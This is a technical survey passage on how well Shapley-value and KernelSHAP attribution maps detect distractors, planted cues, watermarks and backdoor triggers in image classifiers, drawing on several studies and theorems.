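With either selector, the least core gives each distractor −10. Without a selector, the paper's solver returned +5 for one distractor and −25 for the other, though the two are interchangeable.

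The least core gives the correct sign, but its total of −20 is far from the 50 points the distractors take off the full picture's score. The sign of the Shapley value also depends on the grid. If one cell contains both distractors, its value is −2.

Kera and colleagues then tested 60 games with 10 or 14 players. When they used every coalition, the Shapley value was negative for 64% of the distractors, and the least core with the smallest sum of squares was negative for all of them. But the Shapley values ranked every pair of distractors correctly by how harmful they were, while that version of the least core ranked only a third of the pairs correctly. When they used a random 10% of the coalitions, the same version of the least core was negative for 88% of the distractors.

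### What the theorem guarantees

In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan and colleagues apply the idea to image classifiers. A region D is a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the picture, C, lowers the score for the class under study by at least some positive amount γ, even if the predicted label doesn't change.

Their main theorem compares the region's Shapley value, with D treated as one player, to any shares in the least core. The key step is short. The shares add up to v(N), and the cells in C must get at least v(C) − ε\*, where ε\* is the smallest possible ε. Whatever remains for D therefore satisfies

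$$x(D)\ \le\ v(N)-v(C)+\varepsilon^*$$

The theorem also assumes that the average effect of D never rises as more of C becomes visible. Suppose C has m cells, and the average effect of D is still above β when k of them are visible, where k is less than m. The Shapley value then exceeds the least-core share by at least δ whenever

$$\frac{k+1}{m+1}(\beta+\gamma)\ \ge\ \varepsilon^*+\delta$$

The gap is guaranteed only if the change in the region's effect between small and large coalitions is large compared with ε\*. The six-player game meets this condition because the distractors together add 10 until the last useful cell appears and then subtract 50.

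The theorem is correct, but the first inequality makes the least core look less remarkable, because it caps D's credit at the effect of removing D from the whole picture, plus some slack. Anyone who already suspects a region can measure that effect directly, with one extra run and no slack. The least core would be more useful for finding distractors nobody suspected, if it could be computed reliably.

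### A red marker on a cat

In the controlled experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to tell dogs, cats and birds apart. They put a red marker on every dog picture, on 30% of the cat pictures and on no bird pictures. They explained the cat logit for marked cat pictures, using an 8-by-8 grid of patches. When the visible patches gave little evidence of a cat, adding the marker raised the ResNet's cat logit by 0.351 on average. When the patches gave strong evidence, adding the marker lowered it by 0.373. For the transformer, the changes were +0.917 and −1.331.

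They also searched for natural examples in Salient ImageNet, a collection of ImageNet photographs with labels for regions outside the main object. They found 354 contextual distractors for one network and 108 for the other, and compared them with 200 random regions per network. The marker figures below are averages per patch, and the others are totals per region:

| Region | Network | Shapley value | Least core |
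|---|---|---|---|
| Red marker | ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Red marker | Transformer | 0.419 | −0.221 |
| Natural distractor | ResNet-50 | 2.338 | 1.262 |
| Natural distractor | Transformer | 2.177 | 1.645 |
| Random region | ResNet-50 | 0.614 | 0.838 |
| Random region | Transformer | 1.810 | 1.959 |

The Shapley value was higher than the least core value for over 80% of the natural distractors, but for only 33% and 41% of the random regions. In a photograph of a stove, for example, the fire had a Shapley value of 3.60 and a least core value of 0.85. Adding the fire to a picture that already showed most of the stove lowered the stove logit from 9.00 to 7.80.

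The least core reduces the fire's credit but keeps it positive, and on average it does the same for the natural distractors. A reader who took the least core's map to show the fire's effect in the whole photograph would still get the sign wrong.

The experiments don't test the theorem directly either. The proof depends on the constraint for C, the coalition that shows everything except the distractor. The researchers couldn't include every constraint, so they sampled coalitions by showing each patch with probability 1/2. With 64 patches, each sample has a one in 2^64 chance of being C, so that constraint was almost certainly missing.

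For the natural images, they also used the selector that makes shares as equal as possible. That alone would tend to lower high shares and raise low ones, which is the pattern in the ResNet rows. It explains the transformer results less convincingly, because there the distractors start above the random regions and end up below them. The researchers kept only regions that helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones, so the results don't show how common such regions are.

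### Is the average at fault, or the classifier?

The classifier responds to the marker in both ways, and the Shapley value averages those responses correctly, but the average does not show that they have opposite signs. The result depends partly on how the average is weighted. Nagarajan and colleagues also treated the marker as a single player and computed weighted Banzhaf values, which show each of the other patches with probability p. As p rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the gap between these values and the least core fell from 0.457 to −0.145 for the ResNet, and from 1.742 to −0.093 for the transformer. An ordinary average can therefore match the least core if it gives enough weight to nearly whole pictures.

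The per-patch results support the same conclusion for one network, the ResNet. Replacing the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value at p = 0.5, the same probability used to sample the least core's constraints, removed about 80% of the ResNet's gap but only 10% of the transformer's.

Explaining the logit instead of the probability may also have contributed. If the training set had equal numbers of dogs, cats and birds, only 23% of the pictures with a marker were cats. Adding a marker to an otherwise hidden picture should therefore lower a well-calibrated probability of "cat" from 33% to 23%. The cat logit can still rise if the dog logit rises more. A map explaining the probability, with the usual Shapley average, might have given the marker a negative share.

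The distractor problem comes mainly from reading an average as the effect on a particular photograph. The classifier's response to half-hidden pictures also matters, especially since its training data may not have included any. Kera and colleagues themselves write that the least core's practical advantages over the Shapley value "remain incompletely understood".

### Products and beetles

Kumar and colleagues object to Shapley values for a much wider range of models. Suppose a model multiplies its inputs, which are independent and average zero. Leaving out any input makes the expected product zero, so only the full set of inputs has a nonzero value, and every input gets an equal share of it. With inputs of 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input's exact Shapley value is 1/3, even though raising each input by 0.1, one at a time, would increase the output by 0.01, 0.1 and 1 respectively.

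Efficiency and symmetry alone require this equal split, because no input adds anything until all the others are present. Kumar and colleagues also question additivity, without which the Shapley value would not be unique. They agree that it suits models that are sums, but see little reason to impose it on other models. They quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms.

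Their other objection is to averaging over every possible comparison. People who ask for an explanation usually have a particular comparison in mind, and they tend to prefer necessary causes. One example, from the philosopher Peter Lipton, is a beetle that grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, the temperature was necessary for its long wings, but neither mutation was. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. They rank the temperature first, as Lipton would, but they don't show that only the temperature was necessary.

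These misreadings happen in practice. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists did not accurately understand SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

### Same share, opposite behaviour

Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single input, x, and the score 2 − (x − 1)². When x is 1, the score is 2. The average score over the data is 0, so x gets a Shapley value of +2. Any change to x would lower the score, but someone hoping for a higher score might take the positive value to mean that x should go up.

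Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalize this kind of example in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers any method that, like SHAP, is complete (the shares add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline) and linear (if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function). They prove that for any share a feature might get, and any way the output might respond to small changes in that feature, some model has both.

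It follows that no test based only on the shares can reliably tell two such responses apart, such as rising and falling. If the test recognises the first correctly with probability p in the worst case, and the second with probability q, then

$$p+q\le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, which is why the authors compare SHAP to random guessing.

The theorem applies only if the baseline includes values outside the range of small changes, as black paint usually does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, which is true of ordinary neural networks. But its worst case covers every model in that class, including ones that no training run would produce. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but gives little information about how often maps of trained networks are misleading.

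It also concerns small changes to a feature, whereas a KernelSHAP cell is either fully visible or fully hidden. The first three rows of the two-cell table show that the same thing can happen when whole cells are hidden. In those rows, hiding a cell with a share of 0.5 can cause a drop of 0, 0.5 or 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on three standard image collections, with ten networks for each. They checked whether the shares could predict how the output responds when a single pixel changes by up to 10% of its range. SHAP did about as well as guessing, but plain gradients and LIME did no better, so the theorem probably isn't the main explanation. The effect of a single pixel is also much harder to predict than the effects of 50 large cells.

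They advise stating the question first, then testing it by running the model. For one pixel, their formula gives five runs a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output, if the output can't change faster than the pixel does. For ten pixels that can change independently, a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 runs. One run is enough to test the effect of hiding a whole watermark, but that is a narrower question.

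### Irrelevant by logic

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. Some sets of features guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee.

In one example, a classifier has three inputs, each 0 or 1. It returns the second input if the first is 1, and the third if the first is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The first two values guarantee this, so the third is irrelevant. But its Shapley value is 1/8, because the value function averages over all possible values of the missing inputs, and the third input matters whenever the first is 0. For the input (1, 1, 1), the first input is relevant but its Shapley value is 0, again because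 positive and negative contributions cancel.

A fixed background can make the problem worse. Replacing missing inputs with zeros, like painting parts of an image black, gives the irrelevant third feature in (1, 0, 1) a Shapley value of 1/2. The relevant second feature gets 0 because it already matches the background.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to true-or-false functions with any number of variables, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends it to models with continuous inputs and outputs. These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are among image classifiers.

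The logical definition also seems a poor fit for photographs. Under it, relevance depends on whether a prediction stays the same for every possible content of the hidden cells, including a large picture of a different animal, so almost any large cell counts as relevant.

The critics have softened their conclusion. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) argued that Shapley values can still be used if the SHAP scores are defined differently.

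### A well-defined question, and a longer answer

The simplest defence is that Shapley values are meant to divide up a difference in the model's output, not to measure the effect of removing a feature. Kumar and colleagues report a version of this from Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, who use the values to answer "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", where r is a reference input. For a photograph, the values divide the difference between the model's output on the full picture and its output on a blank one. If either of two watermarks is enough to produce the full output, giving each 0.5 is a reasonable division. It is a mistake to read that 0.5 as the effect of removing one watermark, because the other would still be enough.

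This is a good defence of the Shapley values but a weaker defence of the heatmap. A published map is usually meant to show how the model's output would change if part of the photograph were different, and dividing the output among regions doesn't show that.

Interaction values recover some of the missing information. For two cells, i and j, and a set T of other visible cells, the interaction is what the pair adds together minus what each adds alone:

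$$\Delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, extend KernelSHAP's regression to estimate a weighted average of this over all T. They prove that the method is correct for pairs, and support it for larger groups with experiments. Each cell's own value is then its Shapley value minus half of its interactions, so that everything still adds up to the total. In the two-cell examples, this separates all the classifiers:

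| Rule | A | B | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either cell is enough | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each cell adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both cells are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The cells cancel | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Neither cell matters | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative pair value indicates redundancy or conflict, and a positive one means the cells work together. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts the price of a house in San Francisco, and the ordinary Shapley values credit both latitude and longitude. When the explanation includes pairs, the positive effect of latitude disappears, and the credit moves to the combination of the two, which identifies the city.

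Pairwise interactions describe the six-player distractor game less well, because its bonus depends on all six cells at once. Each distractor keeps its own value of +3 and has an interaction of −3 with each of the four useful cells. The interaction between the two distractors is +12. Across both distractors, these terms sum to −6, so the pairwise model predicts that hiding both would raise the score by 6, when it actually raises it by 50.

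Interactions are also hard to display. The shapiq tutorial *Explaining a Vision Transformer* divides an image into only nine patches, which already form 36 pairs. A 7-by-7 grid has 1,176 pairs, most of them between patches that don't touch, so there is no obvious way to colour them on the photograph.

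## Planted cues: do the maps find what the model is known to use?

The two-cell classifiers had written rules, so it was easy to see where a map misled. A trained network has no such rule, but researchers can approximate one by planting a cue. They alter the training pictures so that something artificial, such as a watermark, predicts the label. They then train a network, confirm from its behaviour that it uses the cue, and check whether the map highlights it.

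The hard part of a planted-cue test is confirming that the network uses the cue. Suppose a cancer centre stamps its X-rays and supplies most of the cancer cases in a training set. A network trained on that set might reach high accuracy by using the stamp, the tumours or both. If the map doesn't highlight the stamp, either the map is wrong or the network doesn't use the stamp.

### Birds with random labels

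Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this problem by making the labels random. They collected 1,200 photographs of each species in four pairs of birds that networks easily confuse, such as common terns and Forster's terns. For each experiment they took one pair and reassigned the labels at random, so the bird itself carried no information about its label. They then altered every picture in one of the two new classes, in one of five ways:

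- blurring the edges of the picture
- darkening the centre
- shifting the colours in a vertical stripe
- replacing random pixels in a vertical stripe
- adding a watermark, "IMG" and four random digits, somewhere inside a fixed rectangle

A classifier that ignores the alteration would get only half the labels right on average. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. With 200 test pictures, the chance of a single network doing that by luck is below one in 10^43, so these 70 networks must have used the alteration.

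For each map, the researchers measured the share of attribution inside R, the region that the alteration could affect:

$$\text{Attr\%}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

Here s is a pixel's attribution, and the vertical bars make negative values count as positive. Only R contains information about the label, so Zhou and colleagues expected a good map to score close to 100%.

None of the five methods they tested did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the altered regions, which covered an average of 40% of the picture. A map that spread its attribution evenly would average 40%, as would a map of random numbers. Going by these averages, an altered pixel got a little over three times as much attribution as an unaltered one. SHAP's score is about halfway between the 40% of an even spread and the 100% of a perfect map.

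The SHAP method here was GradientSHAP, not KernelSHAP. It estimates a value for every pixel from the network's gradients, along paths from other pictures to the one it explains. It doesn't group pixels into cells, and its background was the entire test set, so the 69% can't be applied to a grid map with grey squares. The measure also penalises noise, because small positive and negative errors outside the region add up instead of cancelling.

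A more basic doubt about the 100% target is that near-perfect accuracy proves the network's decisions depend on the cue, but not that its score depends on nothing else. A network could give one marked bird a probability of 0.99 and another 0.90 because of the branches behind them, and still label both correctly. A faithful map of that score would give the branches some credit. This probably doesn't account for a third of the attribution, but a map that gives the cue somewhat less than 100% need not be wrong.

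### A watermark that isn't there

The maps often identified the watermark in marked pictures more easily than its absence in unmarked ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network checks for a watermark and predicts the other class when it detects none. They also point out that a method like LIME can easily hide a watermark but can't easily create one.

The choice of background decides whether a Shapley map can show an absence at all. Suppose a classifier's score is 1 if the watermark is present and 0 otherwise, and the watermark always fits in the same cell. With a fixed colour, hiding cells in an unmarked picture never produces a watermark, so the score stays at 0 and the map is blank. With patches from other photographs, half of which have the watermark, the cell gets these shares:

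| Picture | Fixed colour | Patches from other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unmarked | 0 | −0.5 |

In the second column, the unmarked picture's map shows an empty corner counting against the class. That is correct, but a reader who has never seen the watermark would struggle to understand it. GradientSHAP had the advantage of the second column because about half of its background pictures carried the alteration. A KernelSHAP map with painted squares would not have that advantage.

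Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the cue was, for example by using watermark text between 7 and 15 pixels high. SHAP gave larger watermarks more attribution, although the networks relied on all of them. The opposite would be more useful in an audit, because people need the most help with cues that are hard to see. SHAP's attribution to the watermark also rose steadily during training as accuracy improved. For the other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was weak or noisy.

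In a further experiment, only some of the labels were random. If a label keeps its original value with probability r, a classifier that sees only the bird can be right at most a fraction r of the time. One that sees the cue can always be right. Treating the bird and the cue as two players, with accuracy as the value function, the cue's share of the gain over guessing must be at least

$$1.5-r$$

for a perfect classifier. When r is 0.8, for example, the cue is owed at least 70%. SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell as r rose, as this bound would suggest, but its attribution to the other alterations showed no such trend. Zhou and colleagues find it concerning that many maps are inconsistent with the Shapley axioms. That seems too strong for SHAP, because the bound divides accuracy over a whole dataset while a SHAP map divides one picture's score. These are two different games.

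### A trigger that KernelSHAP missed

Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Explain Any Concept* (2023), tested KernelSHAP itself. They used networks with a planted trigger, a pattern that makes a network output one particular class. The networks were ResNet-18s that classify the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, and the triggers were of two known types, BadNet and TrojanNN. For 250 pictures with a trigger, Sun and colleagues removed the three patches that each method ranked highest. They then counted how often the trigger still worked:

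| Method that ranked the patches | BadNet | TrojanNN |
|---|---|---|
| None (nothing removed) | 99% | 99% |
| KernelSHAP | 91% | 65% |
| GradientSHAP | 62% | 12% |
| LIME | 57% | 11% |
| Hiding one patch at a time | 47% | 10% |
| Explain Any Concept | 4% | 4% |

Removing three patches chosen by KernelSHAP's ranking disabled only about 8% of the working BadNet triggers. If each trigger fitted inside one patch, choosing three of the 37 patches at random would have done as well.

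Exact Shapley values should do far better on a simple trigger. They assign all the credit to the trigger's patches, whether it fits in one patch or is split across several that are all needed, as the strawberry is on the finer grid. Removing the highest-ranked patch would then be enough to disable the trigger.

It's unclear whether KernelSHAP's estimate was under-sampled, because Sun and colleagues don't report how many runs it used or how large the patches were in this test. They cite Captum's documentation for the method that hides one patch at a time, but it isn't clear whether they also used Captum's KernelSHAP, which defaults to 25 runs.

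Even 25 runs should have been enough to find a simple trigger. With 50 patches and a trigger that fits in one, there are fewer runs than patches, so many sets of shares fit the scores. A standard least-squares routine returns the set with the smallest sum of squares. On average, this gives the trigger's patch a share of about 0.48, while the other patches are typically about 0.07 above or below zero, so the trigger would still rank first by a wide margin.

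A small budget could distort the map more if the trigger covered many small patches, because a few dozen runs can't separate the interactions among them. The network might also have reacted to the removed patches themselves, or the test might contain a mistake. In the same work, KernelSHAP and LIME had almost identical insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-18, so a gap this large is suspicious.

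Explain Any Concept, the method that did best, is also based on Shapley values. It draws 50,000 samples from a small network trained to imitate the original one on a single picture. Its success suggests that Shapley values can find a trigger, although the comparison isn't equal. The method's cells come from Segment Anything, a network that outlines objects, and removing three object-sized cells could erase much of a tiny picture along with the trigger. The test is a reason for caution about KernelSHAP with unreported settings, but it is weak evidence about the Shapley value itself.

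### Dogs in a bamboo forest

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) also included KernelSHAP among the 15 methods they compared in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified pictures of the scenery alone with 97% accuracy.

The researchers compared the maps with two reference maps, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated noise. The first reference map assigns all the importance to the scenery and none to the animal. The second weights the scenery using the same method's map of a picture with no animal. KernelSHAP, with 1,000 runs, scored 0.58 against the first and 0.78 against the second. LIME, with 50 superpixels and 1,000 runs, scored 0.59 and 0.88.

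Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods identify the scenery. KernelSHAP scored 0.78 on the second key, the lowest of the 15 scores, and its standard error was more than twice that of any other method. Sampling noise may partly explain the low score, since the second key compares two KernelSHAP maps, and noise in either lowers their similarity. Some methods also scored very differently on the two keys. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture, scored 0.98 on the second key and 0.075 on the first.

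A more serious problem with the answer keys is that the network may have used the animals too. The 97% shows only that the scenery was sufficient. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data, and it could achieve high accuracy from the animals alone, from the scenery alone and from both together. A map that gave the dog some credit could therefore have been right. Even when the dog is cut out of the scenery, the hole still shows its outline.

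In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling classifiers of dog breeds. They saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. The maps came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the picture) and integrated gradients, not from KernelSHAP. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for one that had learned to rely on the scenery. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the second classifier's maps highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended it anyway.

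### When nobody has named the cue

These participants had at least seen pictures that contained the misleading scenery. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the analyst doesn't know what to look for. Its example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

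They planted three cues: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. To confirm that a network used a cue, they added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They considered a network to rely on the cue if more than 85% switched, and to be normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class. This tests reliance on the cue more directly than accuracy on scenery does.

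The study tested four gradient-based attribution methods and did not include KernelSHAP or LIME. When the picture contained a tag and the network used it, the maps usually highlighted it. They also highlighted it when the network didn't use it. The scores below, for dog pictures with a tag, give each map's similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag:

| Method | Network that uses the tag | Normal network |
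|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An analyst who saw the tag highlighted in a map could hardly tell which network the map came from. The plain gradient even scored higher for the normal network. The X-ray tasks showed a clearer difference, especially for bone age, but false alarms were a problem there too. A tag may receive attribution simply because it is conspicuous. Clark and colleagues tested this possibility with watermarked images of cats and dogs.

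In theory, exact Shapley values raise no false alarms about a tag that never affects the score, because the null-player property gives that tag a value of zero. But "normal" in this study means that the predicted class rarely changes, and the score may still change.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps for pictures without the cue. They argue that if the maps look alike, nothing will alert the engineer. Guided backpropagation's maps were fairly similar, with scores from 0.64 to 0.75 for the tag. The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak similarity by the study's own rule of thumb, so the scores alone don't show that the two networks' maps look the same. But even if the maps differ, the engineer can't tell, because she has only one network and no second map to compare. All the methods struggled with the blur, even when the analyst knew about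 it.

A study with 200 participants supports the conclusion better. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw training pictures ranked by their influence on the prediction, and some saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a user-defined concept. A control group saw only predictions. The researchers warned roughly half of the participants, chosen at random, about possible misleading cues, but not the rest.

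For a network that relied on a cue, the median recommendation was 4 out of 5 in the control group and 3 among participants who saw SmoothGrad maps, with or without a warning. The maps made people less confident in the network but didn't lead them to reject it. Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV works only for concepts that someone has defined, so this success depended on knowing the cue in advance.

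### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most of these results come from ResNets and small convolutional networks, and they may not apply to newer architectures. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including several kinds of vision transformer. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. The comparison included GradientSHAP and LIME but not KernelSHAP, and it used no planted cues.

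Researchers have kept using planted cues, mainly to test methods other than KernelSHAP. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) turned backdoor triggers into a standard benchmark. Its examples cover ResNets and three families of methods, based on activation maps, gradients and paths between images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used photographs of faces in which a watermark was usually bolder on smiling people. It made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit backwards through the network. In these maps, a bold watermark counted against "not smiling" even when the mouth supported that label.

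A cue can show up in maps before it has much effect on accuracy. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) put a watermark on a varying share of the training pictures for a classifier of horses and zebras, and averaged LRP maps over many test pictures. With a quarter of the training pictures marked, the watermark's average rank among 12 segments was already about 2.3, while accuracy changed by only 3.6%. With more pictures marked, the rank improved only slightly, to 1.5, but the change in accuracy grew to 50%. This is a good argument for averaging maps over many pictures, although every test picture contained the watermark and one of the 12 segments was reserved for it.

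*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also covers the absent cue, using a network that learned to associate a white square in the corner with the class "automobile". On pictures with the square, the map peaked in that corner 96% of the time for plain gradients and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients. On pictures without the square, the map still peaked there 56% and 92% of the time. The textbook treats this as a reason to trust Grad-CAM more. That makes sense to a reader who knows about the square, but anyone else would see an empty corner highlighted and might blame the method.

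The closest recent test of Shapley values is Nagarajan and colleagues' red-marker experiment. The map located the marker, which is only part of what a map has to do, but gave the wrong sign for the marker's effect on a nearly whole picture. None of the new tests repeats Zhou's or Sun's comparison with KernelSHAP on a current network and a stated grid, background and budget.

### Confirming a cue and discovering one

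Planted-cue tests support a limited use of maps. If an analyst suspects a visible cue, has pictures that contain it and computes the map for the class associated with it, the map will often highlight the cue. Adebayo and colleagues give nearly the same advice in their 2022 study. But that analyst hardly needs a map, because she can add the cue to some pictures, remove it from others and see how the predictions change. This takes one extra run per picture and also rules out false alarms. Zhou and colleagues point out that this works for any artefact known in advance, and that people turn to maps because they can't anticipate them all.

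Discovering a cue takes more luck. The analyst has to look at a picture that contains it, and if only 5% of pictures do, there is a 36% chance that a sample of 20 contains none. The cells also have to separate the cue from its surroundings, which is difficult when the cue is a blur or a slight change of colour. Finally, she has to recognise the highlighted patch as a cue, not noise. *Introduction to Computer Vision* says that visualisation tools can reveal a shortcut, "but only if you know to check".

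Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, try to rely less on the analyst's visual judgement. Their method, OSCAR, ranks regions by their attribution over a whole test set and compares the rankings of three networks: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data, and one that predicts a sensitive attribute such as sex. If the audited network's ranking resembles the sex classifier's, it may be using sex as a shortcut, even if nobody can see the relevant signs in a brain scan. The analyst doesn't have to know what the cue looks like or where it is, but still has to name the suspected attribute and have labels for it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) looks for several groups of shortcuts in one network, but it also starts from known sensitive attributes.

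Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before any audit, in which the analyst trains a network that is certain to use a known cue and checks whether the planned method finds it. For KernelSHAP, that means using the same cells, background and budget as in the real audit. An analyst who skips the dry run has little idea what her map can detect. But a dry run that finds a watermark doesn't show whether the same settings would find a blur.

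## Does the map follow the model or the image? The cat-and-dog watermark study

A map may highlight a hospital tag because the network learned to use it, or because the tag is bright and has sharp edges. Clark and colleagues designed their study, published in February 2026, to separate these explanations. It revisits a well-known 2019 finding by Lapuschkin and colleagues, who applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a classifier of horses and cars and found that the maps highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so they took the maps as evidence that the classifier relied on it. Clark and colleagues asked whether the maps would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

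### Three training sets

The study used three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs, all shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. In the shortcut version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a watermark, a pale, translucent logo near the top of the picture. In the balanced version, half of the pictures of each animal have the watermark, so it carries no information about the label. The clean version has no watermarks.

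For each version, the researchers split the pictures at random into training, validation and test sets, five times over. They trained five small convolutional networks on each split, for a total of 25 networks per version, and tested every network on all three kinds of test pictures. The scores below are the chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture (a measure called AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5):

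| Training pictures | Tested on shortcut pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Clean | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

In the first row, the shortcut networks' score drops sharply when the watermark stops predicting the label, which confirms that they learned the shortcut. The balanced networks do about equally well on all three.

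The researchers then made maps for 1,440 test pictures, each with and without the watermark. They used five methods with default settings: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, two variants of LRP, and deconvolution, which passes a signal back through the network and keeps only its positive parts. They also used two controls that involve no network, a Laplace filter, which marks edges, and the picture's own pixel values.

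For each map, they compared the average attribution on the watermark's pixels, W, with the average over all D pixels:

$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}a_i}$$

RIW stands for relative importance on the watermark, and a is the absolute value of a pixel's attribution, averaged over the three colour channels. An RIW of 1 means that the watermark's share of the attribution equals its share of the picture's area. The watermark covers 12% of the picture, so a map with all its attribution there would score about 8.3.

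### How little training matters

These are the averages for Gradient SHAP and the two controls, with cats and dogs combined:

| Source of the map | Watermark present | Watermark absent |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut networks | 1.83 | 1.11 |
| Balanced networks | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| Clean networks | 2.32 | 1.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.69 | 1.06 |
| Pixel values | 1.40 | 0.98 |

The maps assign the most attribution to the watermark for the clean networks, which never saw one in training, and the balanced networks come close to the shortcut networks. The other four methods follow broadly the same pattern, as do the results of a second experiment in which the watermark's position varied. If maps revealed what a network had learned, the shortcut networks should stand out.

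Clark and colleagues summarise this with R², the proportion of the variation in RIW that a factor explains. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explains 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method, while the network's training, shortcut or balanced, explains at most 3%.

The 3% applies only to that comparison. When the clean networks are included, training explains 8% to 31% of the variation (10% for Gradient SHAP), mostly because the maps for these networks attribute so much to a watermark that was absent from their training images. This is a real effect of training, but it is the opposite of what would help someone find shortcuts, since a useful map would attribute less to the watermark in networks that were trained without it.

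Even for the comparison between shortcut and balanced training, the figure understates the effect of training. The calculation pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the large difference between the two groups outweighs everything else. The published averages and standard errors for Gradient SHAP imply that training explains about 10% among watermarked pictures alone, not 2%.

This is still too little to be useful to an auditor. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would assign about 63% of watermarked maps to the right kind of network, compared with 50% by chance. An auditor would probably do worse than 63%, because Clark and colleagues averaged each picture's score over five networks, and an auditor has only one.

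### Sensitive to a mark it never learned

The accuracy table suggests that the clean networks' high scores aren't simply a failure of the maps. Adding the watermark changes these networks' output, even though they can't have learned anything about it. Their accuracy is 0.898 on clean pictures and 0.847 on the shortcut test set.

The table also suggests that the watermark pushed scores towards "cat" on average. The balanced and shortcut test sets both have watermarks on half of their pictures, so the fall from 0.871 on the balanced set to 0.847 on the shortcut set must come from which pictures have them. In the shortcut set these are mostly dogs, so a push towards "dog" would have improved the result. The results also varied more than three times as much between networks on the shortcut set as on the balanced set. This suggests that the direction of the push differed between networks, as one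 would expect if training had not shaped their reaction to the watermark.

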